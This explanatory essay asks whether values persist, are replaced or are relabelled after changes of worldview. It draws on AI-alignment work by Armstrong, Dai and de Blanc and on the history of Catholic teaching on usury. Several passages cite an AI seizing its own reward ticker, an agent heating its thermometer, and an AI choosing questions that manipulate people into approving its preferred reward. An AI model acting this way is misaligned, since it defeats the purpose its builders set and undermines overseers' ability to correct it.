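# Whether human values survive changes of worldview or are relabelled afterwards as "true values"

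## What it would mean for a value to survive a change of worldview

People revise their beliefs over a lifetime, and over longer periods societies revise the concepts they use to state those beliefs. Most people who go through such a change say that their underlying values stayed the same. They may be right. But a new value may have replaced the old one without their noticing, or they may have kept part of the old value and later called that part what they had valued all along.

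Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for something close to the last of these in July 2022. He was exchanging comments with Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), under a post by Turner and Quintin Pope, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment".

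### The exchange between Armstrong and Turner

In their post, Turner and Pope advised anyone who wants to build a machine that cares about a specific thing to look first at minds that already do. Some people care about diamonds and many care about dogs, so something in the way people learn must produce these values. Turner and Pope treat that unknown mechanism as better evidence than speculation about idealised programs.

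Armstrong objected that human values are not especially stable. He wrote that people can change only so far, and that they call whatever stays fixed within those limits "our human values". Turner replied by imagining that he had a range of pills, each of which would change his values in a way he could foresee. He asked whether Armstrong predicted that Turner would pick one that left his new values almost completely at odds with his old ones. Armstrong conceded that he had started from the wrong angle, and restarted his argument with the example of a machine.

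Suppose an AI runs a company and receives its reward from the share price shown on a ticker. While the AI is weak, it can raise that number only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it can take over the ticker. Researchers call seizing control of one's own reward signal "wireheading". Armstrong argued that the reward function stays the same throughout. The ticker and the company's value move together until the AI gains the power to separate them, and then it follows the ticker. He called this a "perfectly correct extrapolation" of the function it started with.

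Armstrong then considered people, whose values before contraception seemed to form a bundle that he wrote as "have children, enjoy sex". Contraception let them enjoy sex without having children, and many did. Whether this extended their old values correctly depends on who is judging. Armstrong thought that it mainly did by the values most people hold now, though some people still strongly disagree. He guessed that a survey taken before contraception would have brought very mixed replies, especially if medicine had made childbirth safe long before. To show that the true values had survived, someone would have to interpret those replies in one particular way, which others could dispute. He concluded that people have kept what they have "retrospectively designated" as their true values.

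In the end, he saw some truth in calling people rationalising beings instead of rational ones, but he would not go "the whole hog". He rejected the claim that people maintain their values across such changes, but accepted that they "sorta-kinda maintain and adjust their values", preserving something of their earlier values with some skill and many failures.

Turner replied that contraception is not wireheading. On his account, past rewards of different kinds shaped people's desires, but people now want particular things in the world rather than reward. Wireheading, in which an agent pursues the reinforcement itself, is a much narrower phenomenon than contraception.

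This correction to the analogy is fair, and it may also weaken the idea of a bundle. If the wish for sex and the wish for children were reinforced separately, people may always have had two values that circumstances made them satisfy together. But the argument about the survey does not depend on wireheading. Even if the two wishes were separate, it is still unclear which one a person would have given up if forced to choose, and whether she would have thought the other worth having by itself.

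Turner also held that some mechanism explains why people handle these shifts well, and that researchers should study it. Armstrong agreed that people handle them "quite well", but put more weight on the procedure people follow than on whatever produced it. He compared this to arithmetic, where people may grasp numbers under five by instinct, but they invented a method of addition that works far beyond five. Turner doubted that people grasp even those small numbers by instinct. He thought he and Armstrong disagreed mostly about what is innate and what sort of thing a value is.

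Neither of them distinguished coping with a shift from keeping one's values through it, though "handling a shift well" could mean either. A person can go through a change of worldview without confusion or paralysis and still end up with different values. It is easy to observe that people cope, but this doesn't show whether they kept their values.

### Ontology and model splintering

In this debate, an ontology is the set of things, properties and distinctions someone uses to describe the world, and an ontology change is a change to that set. Someone who stops believing in curses undergoes an ontology change, because a whole category drops out of their description. Learning that a neighbour has died only adds a belief, which they can state in the terms they already use.

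Armstrong calls the resulting problem model splintering. He and his co-author Rebecca Gorman define it as what happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. If a value relied on those concepts, it splinters too. They call the repair value extrapolation, which means extending the value to concepts or situations outside those in which it formed.

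Armstrong's clearest example is honour. Reference works now explain the word as reputation, chastity, a right to precedence, nobility of soul, vengeance and credibility, among other things. A modern reader sees these as loosely connected ideas. Armstrong suggests that someone living in an honour culture would have felt strongly that honour was one well-defined thing, perhaps even a concrete object. He imagines Homer instructing an ancient Greek machine to increase people's honour, and asks how Homer ought to have defined the term. Telling Homer to use modern concepts instead would not help, because those will also splinter into loosely connected ideas. Armstrong thinks that gender is splintering now. In middle-class Victorian England, an observer could infer from someone wearing dresses in public that she could not vote and, if married, could not own property. Wearing dresses now predicts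 much less. He expects the concept of happiness to splinter too.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that most descriptive labels stand for collections of correlated features, not for anything fundamental, and that a label works as long as those features go together. A bundled value is similarly directed at things that always came together, so nobody had to say which of them mattered. Armstrong and Gorman add that one can equally well say that the concepts stayed the same and only the correlation between them broke.

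Some splintered concepts leave no puzzle because they have only one real successor. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong gives the inertial mass of Newtonian physics as an example. Temperature has at least two successors. The everyday idea in "It feels hot today" led both to a quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy and to an account of what people feel. Someone who had always valued a warm house would usually get both at once. If a drug gave her the feeling in a cold room, she would have to say which she had meant, and she might find that she had never meant either in particular.

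### Wei Dai's claim and the physics student

A decade before the exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether people have any method for carrying their values from one worldview to another. His essay "Ontological Crisis in Humans" (2012) begins with a robot built to find loose change around a house, with goals that refer to everyday objects such as coins. A prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics, in which no coins appear, and the robot crashes because its goals no longer refer to anything it can find. Dai took the phrase "ontological crisis" from Peter de Blanc, who had proposed a mathematical way of translating an artificial agent's goals into a new model of the world.

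Dai thought that people are in much the same position as the robot. Their values refer to a self, other people and inert matter, which are part of their everyday model of the world but are not basic items in physics. The everyday model treats pain, for instance, as a tag attached to a person, and a list of particles and positions contains nothing like that. To face the crisis fully, people would have to rebuild their model on physics and translate their values into it. "We currently have little idea how to accomplish this," he wrote. In practice, they keep the old ontology and the old values and use physics for limited purposes, as when an engineer corrects a satellite's clock for relativity but still thinks of her family as persons. Dai doubted that this would keep working if people could copy themselves or merge their minds, and he thought it possible that no principled translation exists.

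The usual reply is that none of this seems to trouble anyone. One reader told Dai that he had no difficulty eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. A first course in quantum mechanics deeply changes students' picture of matter, but another commenter, in a later online argument about AI goals, observed that physics undergraduates do not usually change their tastes in art or stop having sex after taking one.

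The observation about physics students is surely correct, but it fits Dai's account as well as the opposite one. If students go on using the everyday ontology for everyday purposes, their values never had to survive a change in it. They are therefore a poor guide to the cases that would be a real test, where the change reaches the concepts in which people hold the value. Examples are changes in what people think counts as a sin, what a marriage is for, or whether anyone is listening to prayers.

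Another of Dai's readers objected that the everyday model is itself produced by the world, through the senses and the brain, so a value that refers to things in the model already refers to the world through whatever process builds the model. On this view, physics only tells people what they had been talking about. This works well for coins and apples, but it helps less where the old process gives no answer, as with the warm feeling in the cold room. Another commenter pointed out that a great many translations will pass if the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in its original surroundings.

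### New concepts, new beliefs and new options

The phrase "change of worldview" covers three different kinds of event. The first is the arrival of a new concept or the loss of an old one, as happened with honour. The second is a new factual belief stated in existing terms. A mother who learns that a tonic harms infants stops giving it to her baby, and nobody concludes that her values have changed. The third is a new option, where people understand the world much as they did but can now do something they could not before.

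Contraception is mainly a case of new options. Long before modern methods, people knew that intercourse could lead to a child but often did not, since every village had couples who were too old to conceive or never had. Most couples lacked a dependable way to choose sex without procreation. People could understand the new methods without giving up any existing concept, so contraception, Armstrong's leading example, is not strictly an ontology change, and arguments about physics students bear on it only indirectly.

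Armstrong would accept the distinction but deny that it is fundamental. When Filan asked whether his theory covers visiting an unfamiliar place as well as learning new physics, he answered that "all of these are on a continuum". The continuum runs from whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, which has a single trivial answer, to extreme ontology changes where nobody knows what to say. He groups these cases together because the same formal description fits them all. Features that used to occur together no longer do, and someone has to decide how the old concept applies.

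Armstrong illustrates this with a system trained on pictures of faces, in which smiling faces always have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces always have the word "sad". Later the system becomes able to alter the text. This can be described as gaining a power or as learning that text and expression can differ, and he says on AXRP that either is a good way to model it. Contraception can also be described in both ways.

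An even simpler experiment in the same interview bears on what people could have known about themselves beforehand. Armstrong's group used images showing the same handwritten digit twice, one copy above the other. A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, since each curve of each digit could be used to classify the image. Which features are worth distinguishing depends on what other images the system encounters, such as a zero above a one. By the same reasoning, a couple in 1800 had no reason to list every way in which sex, children, affection, household labour and support in old age might be separated, or to say which of them they cared about in each case. Contraception separated sex from having children, and in vitro fertilisation later made it possible to conceive without sex.

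The continuum is useful for theory, but the three sorts of change leave different evidence. People can usually understand the question of whether they would want a new option before it arrives, but nobody can ask them about a new concept before it exists. A Greek of Homer's time could not have said whether he valued reputation or integrity if he had never had to tell them apart, whereas a wife in 1900 could have said whether she wanted sex with her husband without another pregnancy. The earlier record could therefore contain an answer in the case of contraception, so a muddled record there would be stronger evidence against a surviving value than it would be in the case of honour.

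### Three views and what each predicts

On the **persistence view**, the same value existed before and after the change, and only its expression changed. In the case of contraception, this means that people had always valued sex apart from reproduction, and the new methods let them act on that value. If so, the value should have been visible earlier, wherever sex and reproduction were already partly separate. Couples who wanted no more children should have been looking for ways to keep having sex, and couples past childbearing should not have thought sex pointless. Answers to hypothetical questions should also point the same way before and after the change. Rapid adoption of the new methods would fit this view too, but it is weaker evidence than an earlier wish for them, because a new product can also create a new desire.

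The **replacement view** is that people gave up the old value and adopted a different one. If so, the earlier record should show people refusing the separated good when someone offered it or described it to them. If they refused because the methods were dangerous, expensive or unreliable, their refusal is weak evidence of what they valued. If they held that sex without openness to children was wrong however safe the means, and later people disagreed, that looks like replacement. We would also expect some people who lived through the change to describe it as a loss.

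A population's values can be replaced without anyone changing their mind. A commenter on Dai's essay suggested that preferences and ontology form together in childhood and then harden, so that each generation acquires values suited to the world it grew up in. Surveys of a whole population would then record a large shift in values, just as they would if individuals had converted. To tell the two apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time, or at least the same birth cohorts.

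According to the **relabelling view**, people call whatever survived the change their "true value" afterwards, though nothing singled it out beforehand. Even if people have enjoyed sex in every century, on this view nothing made the enjoyment the real value and the children incidental, or the reverse. If the view is right, people's answers before the change should vary with the wording of the question and the occasion, and their accounts afterwards should be far more uniform. Where two communities started from the same bundle of values and kept different parts, each should describe its own part as the original. Someone who thinks values persist would have to say that one community is mistaken or that the two had differed from the start.

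The mixed survey results that Armstrong imagined would not establish relabelling. If half the respondents approved of sex without procreation and half condemned it, each of them might still have held a definite value. The survey would support the relabelling view only if the same respondent gave different answers to equivalent questions or found that she had no answer.

The claim that values are relabelled has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, there was a fact about what people valued most, but neither they nor their descendants had good access to it, and the descendants filled the gap with a flattering description. The stronger version, a claim of indeterminacy, is that no such fact existed. Armstrong's comments to Turner mostly support the weaker version, since he says that it is "never fully clear" what people's true values were. On AXRP he goes further and denies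 that there is a "true essence of human value" waiting to be found. He has also written that whether future people count some feature as part of happiness will be a choice, not the solution to a well-defined problem, although he thinks some choices, such as counting statues of happy people, are plainly wrong. This indeterminacy is partial, because the old value rules out many continuations but leaves several possible.

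Armstrong draws a related distinction for machines that learn from human feedback. The machine should ask more questions if people have a preference but have not expressed it in enough detail. If the preference itself is underdefined, more questions will not help, and someone has to resolve it another way. For people in the past, we can look for more records instead of asking questions. A diary or a better survey could decide the issue if we are only ignorant of what they valued. But if their values were indeterminate, two descriptions would remain equally good even given a complete account of everything they thought, said and would have chosen. Because no real archive is complete, ambiguous records cannot establish indeterminacy, but clear and consistent records can be strong evidence against it for the people they cover.

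## Simple agents whose model of the world is replaced

A programmer can make a complete record of what a small artificial agent values by writing down every state the agent distinguishes, every action it can take and the exact number it attaches to each outcome. If ignorance were the only obstacle, it should be easy to tell whether such an agent's values survived when its model of the world was replaced.

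In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose utility function assigns each state in its model of the world a number for how good that state is. The agent then finds a more accurate model, but its utility function assigns no numbers to the new model's states. De Blanc gives the example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

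### Translating utilities into a new model

De Blanc considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves into a state whose probability depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a signal whose probability depends on the current state. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities for each action, T, and a table of signal probabilities, A. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. Both models have the same possible actions and signals.

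He carries the utilities over with a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The map can match a new state to several old ones, each with some probability, and the new state's utility is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. If a new state corresponds with equal probability to an old state worth 10 and one worth 0, its utility is 5.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Models with identical structure should map onto each other exactly, and models with nearly identical structure should do so approximately. He therefore adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹ (which need not be a true inverse), and looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. Suppose we translate a state in the new model into old states with φ, use the old model to predict the result of an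 action, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar signals.

He measures the remaining error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. The best maps minimise the total:

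Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here x runs over the agent's actions. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two signal terms, which makes the sizes of the tables clash. The version above follows his explanation in words.)

The utility function does not appear in this total, so the maps depend only on how the two models predict. The agent therefore cannot pick a translation because the result is convenient. De Blanc also imagines programmers translating the function into every candidate ontology before they switch the agent on. Nobody would then label something the agent's "true value" afterwards, but the programmers would still have decided for the agent that a value should follow whichever new state plays the most similar part in prediction.

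### The corridor

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the error. It settled on several different solutions, and he reports the best from ten runs. The table below shows that map and the utilities it gives. The last column, which is not in his example, shows the utilities for an agent that had wanted to stand on the second square of the old corridor.

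| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent that wanted the right end of the old corridor still wants the right end of the new one. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it should perhaps stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected. There is some case for that square, because it is three steps from the left end, as the rightmost square was in the old corridor. The old rightmost square was also at the wall, however, and this one is not. The utility function gave the value 1 to a state that had both properties, and nothing in it shows which one mattered.

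The second square used to be one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. These descriptions now pick out squares 2 and 3, and the procedure gives full value to one and about half to the other. The half comes from the way de Blanc chose to measure similarity, not from the agent's old preferences, and a different measure could give a different fraction. Some answers, such as sending the agent to the far right end, are clearly wrong. Several others are defensible, and the complete description of the old agent is not enough to decide among them.

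De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of ontologies and would take too much computation for large ones. It does not yet handle continuous models, steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change. In the corridor, the right end is easy to find in the new model because it produces the same signal as before, but an agent that received new sensors along with the new model would lose that link. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values in new ontologies, since anyone building machines to serve human values might need to know.

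More recently, *Natural Latents* (2025) examines when one agent is guaranteed to be able to translate its concepts into another's. It concerns latent variables, the unobserved quantities that a theory uses to explain observations. A natural latent accounts for the whole connection between several parts of the world, and an observer can also recover it from those parts separately. The paper gives conditions of this kind as both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. Someone with an old theory can use them to make its concepts compatible with later theories, provided that the old theory predicted the relevant parts of the world correctly. For concepts, this is a stronger result than de Blanc's, but it does not settle how to divide a value between two concepts that both translate, as "at the wall" and "three steps from the left end" both do into the five-square corridor.

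### Values defined over percepts

An agent can avoid the problem if its utility function refers only to its percepts, the signals it receives. A new theory of physics doesn't change the list of signals a thermometer can send. An agent whose goal is to keep the reading at 20 degrees therefore has nothing to translate when it learns quantum mechanics. De Blanc's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which always tries to maximise the numbers arriving on its reward channel.

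However, the agent no longer aims at what its builders wanted, which was a warm room. The reading was only a proxy for that. An agent whose utility depends only on the reading can raise it by holding a flame to the thermometer, just as Armstrong's company-running AI could take over the share-price ticker. De Blanc therefore rejects the approach and prefers to put the desired changes in the world directly into the utility function, even though this exposes the function to ontological crises.

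People face the same trade-off. If a father valued only the experience of having a healthy daughter, his values would not depend on any theory of what a daughter is, but he would also lose nothing he valued if someone convincingly deceived him about her health. Few parents would say this describes them. If they are right, at least some human values are about the world and depend on concepts that can change. De Blanc thinks that people and other animals rely partly on something like a reward channel.

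Defining an agent's values over percepts also only partly avoids the problem. The agent's function stays well defined because its designer has assigned a value to every possible sequence of signals, including sequences the agent will never receive, and nobody has done this for a human being. If the designer had assigned values only to the sequences received so far, the function would be undefined as soon as two familiar signals stopped arriving together.

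### Refactoring and splintering

Armstrong's version of the problem applies to many more kinds of model than de Blanc's does. In *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), a post he later replaced with a longer one, he describes a model as a set of features, a set of environments in which they take values, and a probability distribution for making predictions. A refinement is a second model that covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well. A map, q, links each detailed environment in the refined model to the corresponding coarser one in the original.

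Suppose R is a reward function in the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* in the refined model that gives the same reward wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

Many functions pass this test, because it doesn't constrain their values in environments that have no counterpart in the old model. Armstrong therefore asks for a natural refactoring, one that also meets some standard of simplicity. If the reward was an object's momentum and momentum still makes sense in the new model, momentum is the natural choice. The reward function splinters when no refactoring is natural or when several are.

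Much depends on the word "natural", which Armstrong does not define exactly. His slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, list as one of the formalism's weaknesses that transitions between models are still "not so easy to understand". So the formalism shows where a choice is needed but doesn't determine which one to make.

*Reward splintering for AI design* gives an example in which two candidates for an AI's reward gradually diverge. After dealing with the AI, people click either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction", and the AI receives a reward of 1 for a happy click. If it learns to recognise people who arrive in a good mood, it predicts clicks better and its reward is unaffected. It then learns to recognise smiles, and in its training data people who smile almost always click "happy", so the reward could now be for clicks or for smiles. Armstrong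 says that the rewarded feature has splintered but the reward has not, since pursuing either clicks or smiles brings about both. The reward splinters when one no longer reliably accompanies the other, for instance when a smiling person leaves without filling in the survey or a bored person clicks at random.

Armstrong calls a change an environment extension when the features stay the same and the model covers new combinations of them, as with contraception but not with honour. *The Specification Trap* (2025) treats a similar distinction as crucial, arguing that developers can in principle correct a shift in the data by retraining a system, but that a change in what "helpfulness" or "honesty" means is a conceptual problem, not a statistical one. That may be right about how to repair a machine, but it matters less to whether a value survived, because new data can teach an agent what to do in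 new situations without showing what its old value was. This can happen with a bundled value even when every concept stays in place.

### A bundled value in numbers

Suppose a woman values sex at *a* and children at *b*, and that the two always come together. Her only alternative is a single life with neither, which she values at 8. She chooses the pair. With enough further choices between the pair and other things, an observer could work out that it is worth exactly 10 to her. Three women, Agnes, Beatrice and Clara, could all have made these choices:

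| | Sex (*a*) | Children (*b*) | The pair | Ranking once sex is available alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 6 | 4 | 10 | Pair, single life, sex alone |
| Beatrice | 9 | 1 | 10 | Pair, sex alone, single life |
| Clara | 12 | −2 | 10 | Sex alone, pair, single life |

Before sex and having children are separated, the three women behave identically. Afterwards, Agnes would rather stay single than have sex without children. Beatrice prefers sex without children to staying single, but would still rather have both. Clara prefers sex without children even to having both, because children had always been a drawback for her.

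More records of the old kind would fix the sum *a* + *b* more precisely but would not show how it splits, because every earlier choice involved the pair as a whole. Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* gives a measure of how much is at stake in such a gap, which compares the best result that each candidate reward function could achieve separately with the best that a single policy could achieve for a weighted mixture of them. If the three sets of values get equal weight, each woman's best option before the separation is worth 10, and so is the best option for the mixture, so the measure is zero. Once sex is available alone, the women's best options are worth 10, 10 and 12, an average of about 10.7. The mixture values sex alone at only 9, so its best option is still the pair, at 10, and the measure rises to about 0.7 although nobody's values have changed.

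Each woman's later choices are evidence of her earlier values only if those values stayed the same in the meantime, which is what the persistence and replacement views disagree about. Suppose one of the women later chooses sex alone over the pair. This shows that she now values sex at more than 10, but it doesn't prove that she is Clara. She may have valued it at 6 until the new option arrived and then changed, as the replacement view holds.

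The change could have come much earlier. If Agnes's values had drifted from (6, 4) to (12, −2) over twenty years of marriage, the pair would have been worth 10 to her throughout, and none of her choices would have changed. The same is true of a population over several centuries. So constant behaviour while the bundle held is poor evidence that the values inside it stayed constant.

The example also assumes that the value of having both sex and children is the sum of their separate values. Some people may value sex partly because it can lead to a child, or value children partly because they come from a particular union. In an extreme case, a woman would value sex alone at 0, children alone at 0 and the two together at 10. She would have made all the same choices as Agnes, Beatrice and Clara, and it would be a mistake to ask which of the two she really valued.

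### What a question could add

An interviewer can ask about outcomes that nobody can yet choose. Two questions would distinguish Agnes, Beatrice and Clara. The first is whether the respondent would prefer sex with no possibility of children to a single life, and Agnes would say no. The second is whether she would prefer it to sex and children together, and only Clara would say yes. Asking both questions before contraception became available would give evidence of the women's values at that time, without assuming that those values stayed the same afterwards.

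The method works if the respondent already has a value for each separated outcome, as some artificial agents do. Suppose a programmer inspects the AI that learned from clicks and finds that it computes its reward as three times the click minus twice the smile. If people smile exactly when they click, this formula gives the right answer of 1 or 0. It also covers cases where the two separate, so a smile without a click scores −2. An interviewer who asked about such a case would learn a value the AI already had. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, has a function with entries only for the four squares of the old corridor, and it assigns no value to the fifth until someone adopts a rule for translating those entries.

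People may be like either machine, or like one on some matters and the other on the rest. A respondent who had never separated sex from children might have strong feelings about the idea as soon as she heard it, or she might have to work out an answer on the spot from whatever comparison came to mind. She might say yes to sex without the fear of another pregnancy because she thought of the last time her sister gave birth, but no to a deliberately childless marriage because she thought of a couple the village pitied for having no children.

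Armstrong considers a similar problem for an AI that asks people for guidance. If two questions would produce answers implying very different reward functions, an AI that can foresee this is close to choosing its own reward and "getting humans to sign off on it". He suggests training it to prefer questions that people consider honest over those they consider manipulative. But he expects that a sufficiently capable AI could eventually get either answer with questions that all pass as non-manipulative. A survey researcher can foresee much less and usually doesn't want to steer anyone, but she still has to choose one wording. If two fair wordings bring opposite replies from the same person, there is no better reason to treat one reply as what that person valued than the other.

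A preference can be strong and still underdefined. Under the heading "Strong underdefined preferences", Armstrong's slides give the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. He could have been devoted to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without ever having to rank them. If asked in 1985 which he would keep if he had to give up the other two, he might have refused to answer or said that the question made no sense. He had to choose when Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991.

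## Catholic teaching on usury and contraception

For centuries, bishops and priests asked Rome about cases in which two things medieval theologians valued no longer went together, and many of the popes' replies survive. So do the sermons, council decrees and treatises in which the Catholic Church's teachers gave their reasons for particular rules. Catholics believe that the Church cannot err when it teaches definitively on faith and morals, so its theologians have a strong motive to describe any change as faithful to earlier teaching. The older documents let us check those descriptions against the reasons people gave before the change.

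### What the ban on usury covered

In the Middle Ages, usury meant taking any profit on a loan, whereas most people now take it to mean lending at an exorbitant rate. *Authority, Usury and Contraception* (Noonan, 1966) describes the ban on usury as it stood in about 1450, when it was in full force. John T. Noonan, a law professor at Notre Dame, had written histories of the Church's teaching on both usury and contraception. He compared the two because Catholics were arguing over whether the ban on contraception could change as the ban on interest had.

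In 1450 a lender could not ask for more than the sum he had lent, even to cover the risk of losing his money, and whether the borrower was starving or financing a trading venture. Even lending in the hope of a profit was a mortal sin, which theologians called mental usury. But he could invest in a partnership and share its profits if he also shared its risks. He could also buy an annuity paid out of designated revenues, or claim compensation for a loss the loan had caused him. A minority of theologians also let him profit from foreign exchange.

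The ban on usury had very strong authority behind it. General councils in 1139 and 1179 denied usurers Christian burial, among other penalties. A third, at Vienne, ordered that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin be punished as a heretic. In the Latin Bible, Christ tells his hearers to lend "hoping nothing thereby", and popes took this as a command.

The reasons for the ban on usury varied more than the ban itself. In the fourth century Ambrose, bishop of Milan, preached about the misery creditors caused their debtors. Augustine said that God forbids usury and cited a psalm. Gregory of Nyssa thought it unnatural for money to multiply, because God had given fertility only to animals with two sexes. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas argued from fairness in exchange. Someone who drinks wine uses it up, so a merchant who charged once for the wine and again for its use would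 be selling one thing twice. Aquinas thought the same was true of money, because people use it by spending it, so a borrower who returned an equal sum had paid in full.

Theologians revised the rule between 1450 and 1600, largely by building on what it already allowed. They came to accept that a lender could charge for the profit he gave up by not investing the money himself, and a merchant could nearly always point to such a profit. According to Noonan, by the seventeenth century the revised rules could accommodate almost every modern credit transaction. People also stopped thinking of a merchant's money as being like a jug of wine, because he could invest it, and the time he spent without it could now have a price. This was partly a change in ontology, since earlier theologians had not counted that time as a separate thing a lender could sell.

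In 1745 Benedict XIV still upheld the old rule. In *Vix pervenit*, a letter to the bishops of Italy, he warned against treating all profit from money as usury and against treating none of it as usury. In a passage quoted in Practical Distributism's *Our Usurious Economy* (2022), he insisted that a loan by its nature requires the borrower to return only as much as he received. A lender could not excuse a larger repayment on the grounds that the gain was moderate, that the borrower was rich or that the borrower put the money to profitable use. Storck explains in the journal *Communio* that usury in this sense was a charge for the loan itself, with no other ground to justify it.

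In October 2025 Pope Leo XIV condemned usury as a grave sin. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV condemns usury* (2025) defines usury as charging too much interest, and adds that the Church's traditional understanding "has evolved over time". Popes still condemn usury, but the word now refers to a different act. Benedict XIV expressly refused to excuse moderate interest, which is not usury under the current definition.

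### How Catholics explain the change

Noonan considers three ways of reading the medieval documents. Some strict Catholics, including the writer Hilaire Belloc, thought the Church had committed itself irrevocably to banning profit on loans, and that Catholics who took such profits were evading the law or sinning. Nineteenth-century critics such as William Lecky agreed that the Church had made this commitment and concluded that it had reversed itself. The third reading is that the ban was never as binding as it appeared, because Catholics in the banking cities rejected part of it in good conscience. Noonan worries that this would let any group cancel a rule by ignoring it, as Catholic generals could do with the doctrine of the just war.

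He prefers to ask what the ban was for, and answers that it protected justice and charity by shielding the poor from exploitation, encouraging the greedy to share their wealth and helping to distribute capital properly. In his view, an absolute ban served these ends in a village economy, and a different rule served them better in a commercial one. One reason he gives for preferring this reading is that if the documents meant exactly what they appeared to mean, the Church was wrong in either 1450 or 1965, which he thinks a Catholic cannot accept. This premise excludes the replacement view whatever the documents show. His conclusion may still be right, but the fact that he reached it is not independent evidence that the ban's purpose survived.

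Other Catholics argue for continuity in different ways. The moral theologian Germain Grisez, in a passage reproduced in Catholic Monitor's *Usury and the Love of Money* (2019), held that money has changed, so the old teaching remains true although charging interest can now be just. A writer in the Catholic Herald describes the early denunciations as unfocused and says that over the following centuries "it became clear" what was objectionable. That is hard to reconcile with the definitions Noonan collects. Ambrose had already written that whatever a lender adds to the principal is usury.

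Patrick O'Neil's *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1996) gives the traditionalist reply to a later article in which Noonan listed usury among the Church's changes of moral doctrine. O'Neil argues that the Church had the right principle, opposition to economic exploitation, but misapplied it because early economic theory was inadequate. He restates the old judgment as a conditional claim that charging interest is immoral if it works in a certain way. Better theory showed that interest can instead be a fair payment for time and risk, so the old conclusion no longer followed, although the principle had not changed.

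These explanations agree that nothing essential changed, but disagree about what did. Suppose a Medici banker lent to a merchant at a profit in 1450. If O'Neil is right, the banker may have done nothing unjust, and the theologians who condemned him were mistaken about economics. If Grisez is right, money may still have been something nobody could justly charge for, and the theologians were correct. Noonan would say that the rule suited the villages but was already a doubtful fit for Florence.

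### Whether earlier teachers gave these reasons

Earlier teachers did sometimes face loans that earned a profit without exploiting the poor. Ambrose condemned lenders who took a share of a businessman's merchandise instead of interest in money. In the twelfth century the Archbishop of Palermo asked Pope Alexander III whether he could relax the ban to raise a ransom for captives held by the Saracens. The pope refused because both Testaments condemn usury, although charity seemed to favour an exception. In 1232 Gregory IX condemned the sea loan, an arrangement used by Italian traders in which the lender risked losing his capital, as a partner would. In each case they treated the profit on the loan as enough to condemn it, as the replacement view predicts.

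Noonan reports that Catholics in the leading banking centres mostly avoided public pawnbroking and lending to the poor at high rates, but largely ignored the ban on usury when they lent to businesses and governments. Banks usually paid interest on deposits only "at the discretion" of the bank, so that the depositor had no assured profit. Noonan sees this as an attempt to follow the basic thrust of the ban. It did not satisfy the theologians, who considered even the hope of profit a sin. When citizens of Siena told the preacher Bernardine that the state could not exist without usury, he called the objection blasphemy. Antoninus, the Archbishop of Florence, was less certain about people who bought shares in the city's debt. He thought the trade was wrong but would not impose his opinion on others, and he concluded that preachers had best avoid the topic.

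Some lay people had separated exploitation from interest before theologians accepted the distinction. This is evidence that values survive changes of worldview, though bankers had an obvious incentive to find such a distinction.

Aquinas's argument is better evidence that the value survived. He named fairness in exchange as the value at stake long before the rule changed. If lending money is like selling wine, any extra charge is unfair. If the lender gives something up by lending, a charge that covers that loss is fair by the same standard. This resembles the mother who stops giving her baby a harmful tonic, because her value stays the same and her understanding of the facts improves.

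O'Neil's conditional fits Aquinas well but fits the popes' replies less well, because they appealed to Scripture. O'Neil says that once the Church had abandoned the ban, theologians had little difficulty reinterpreting the biblical verses. They could treat Christ's words about lending as a counsel for those who want to do more than duty requires. Here the new reading of the value came after the new rule. Noonan lists the protection of debtors among the ban's purposes, and Ambrose's sermons support this. Noonan also lists the proper distribution of capital, but he quotes no medieval writer who wanted the ban for that reason, and he seems to have inferred that purpose from the rule's effects.

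### Noonan's argument about contraception

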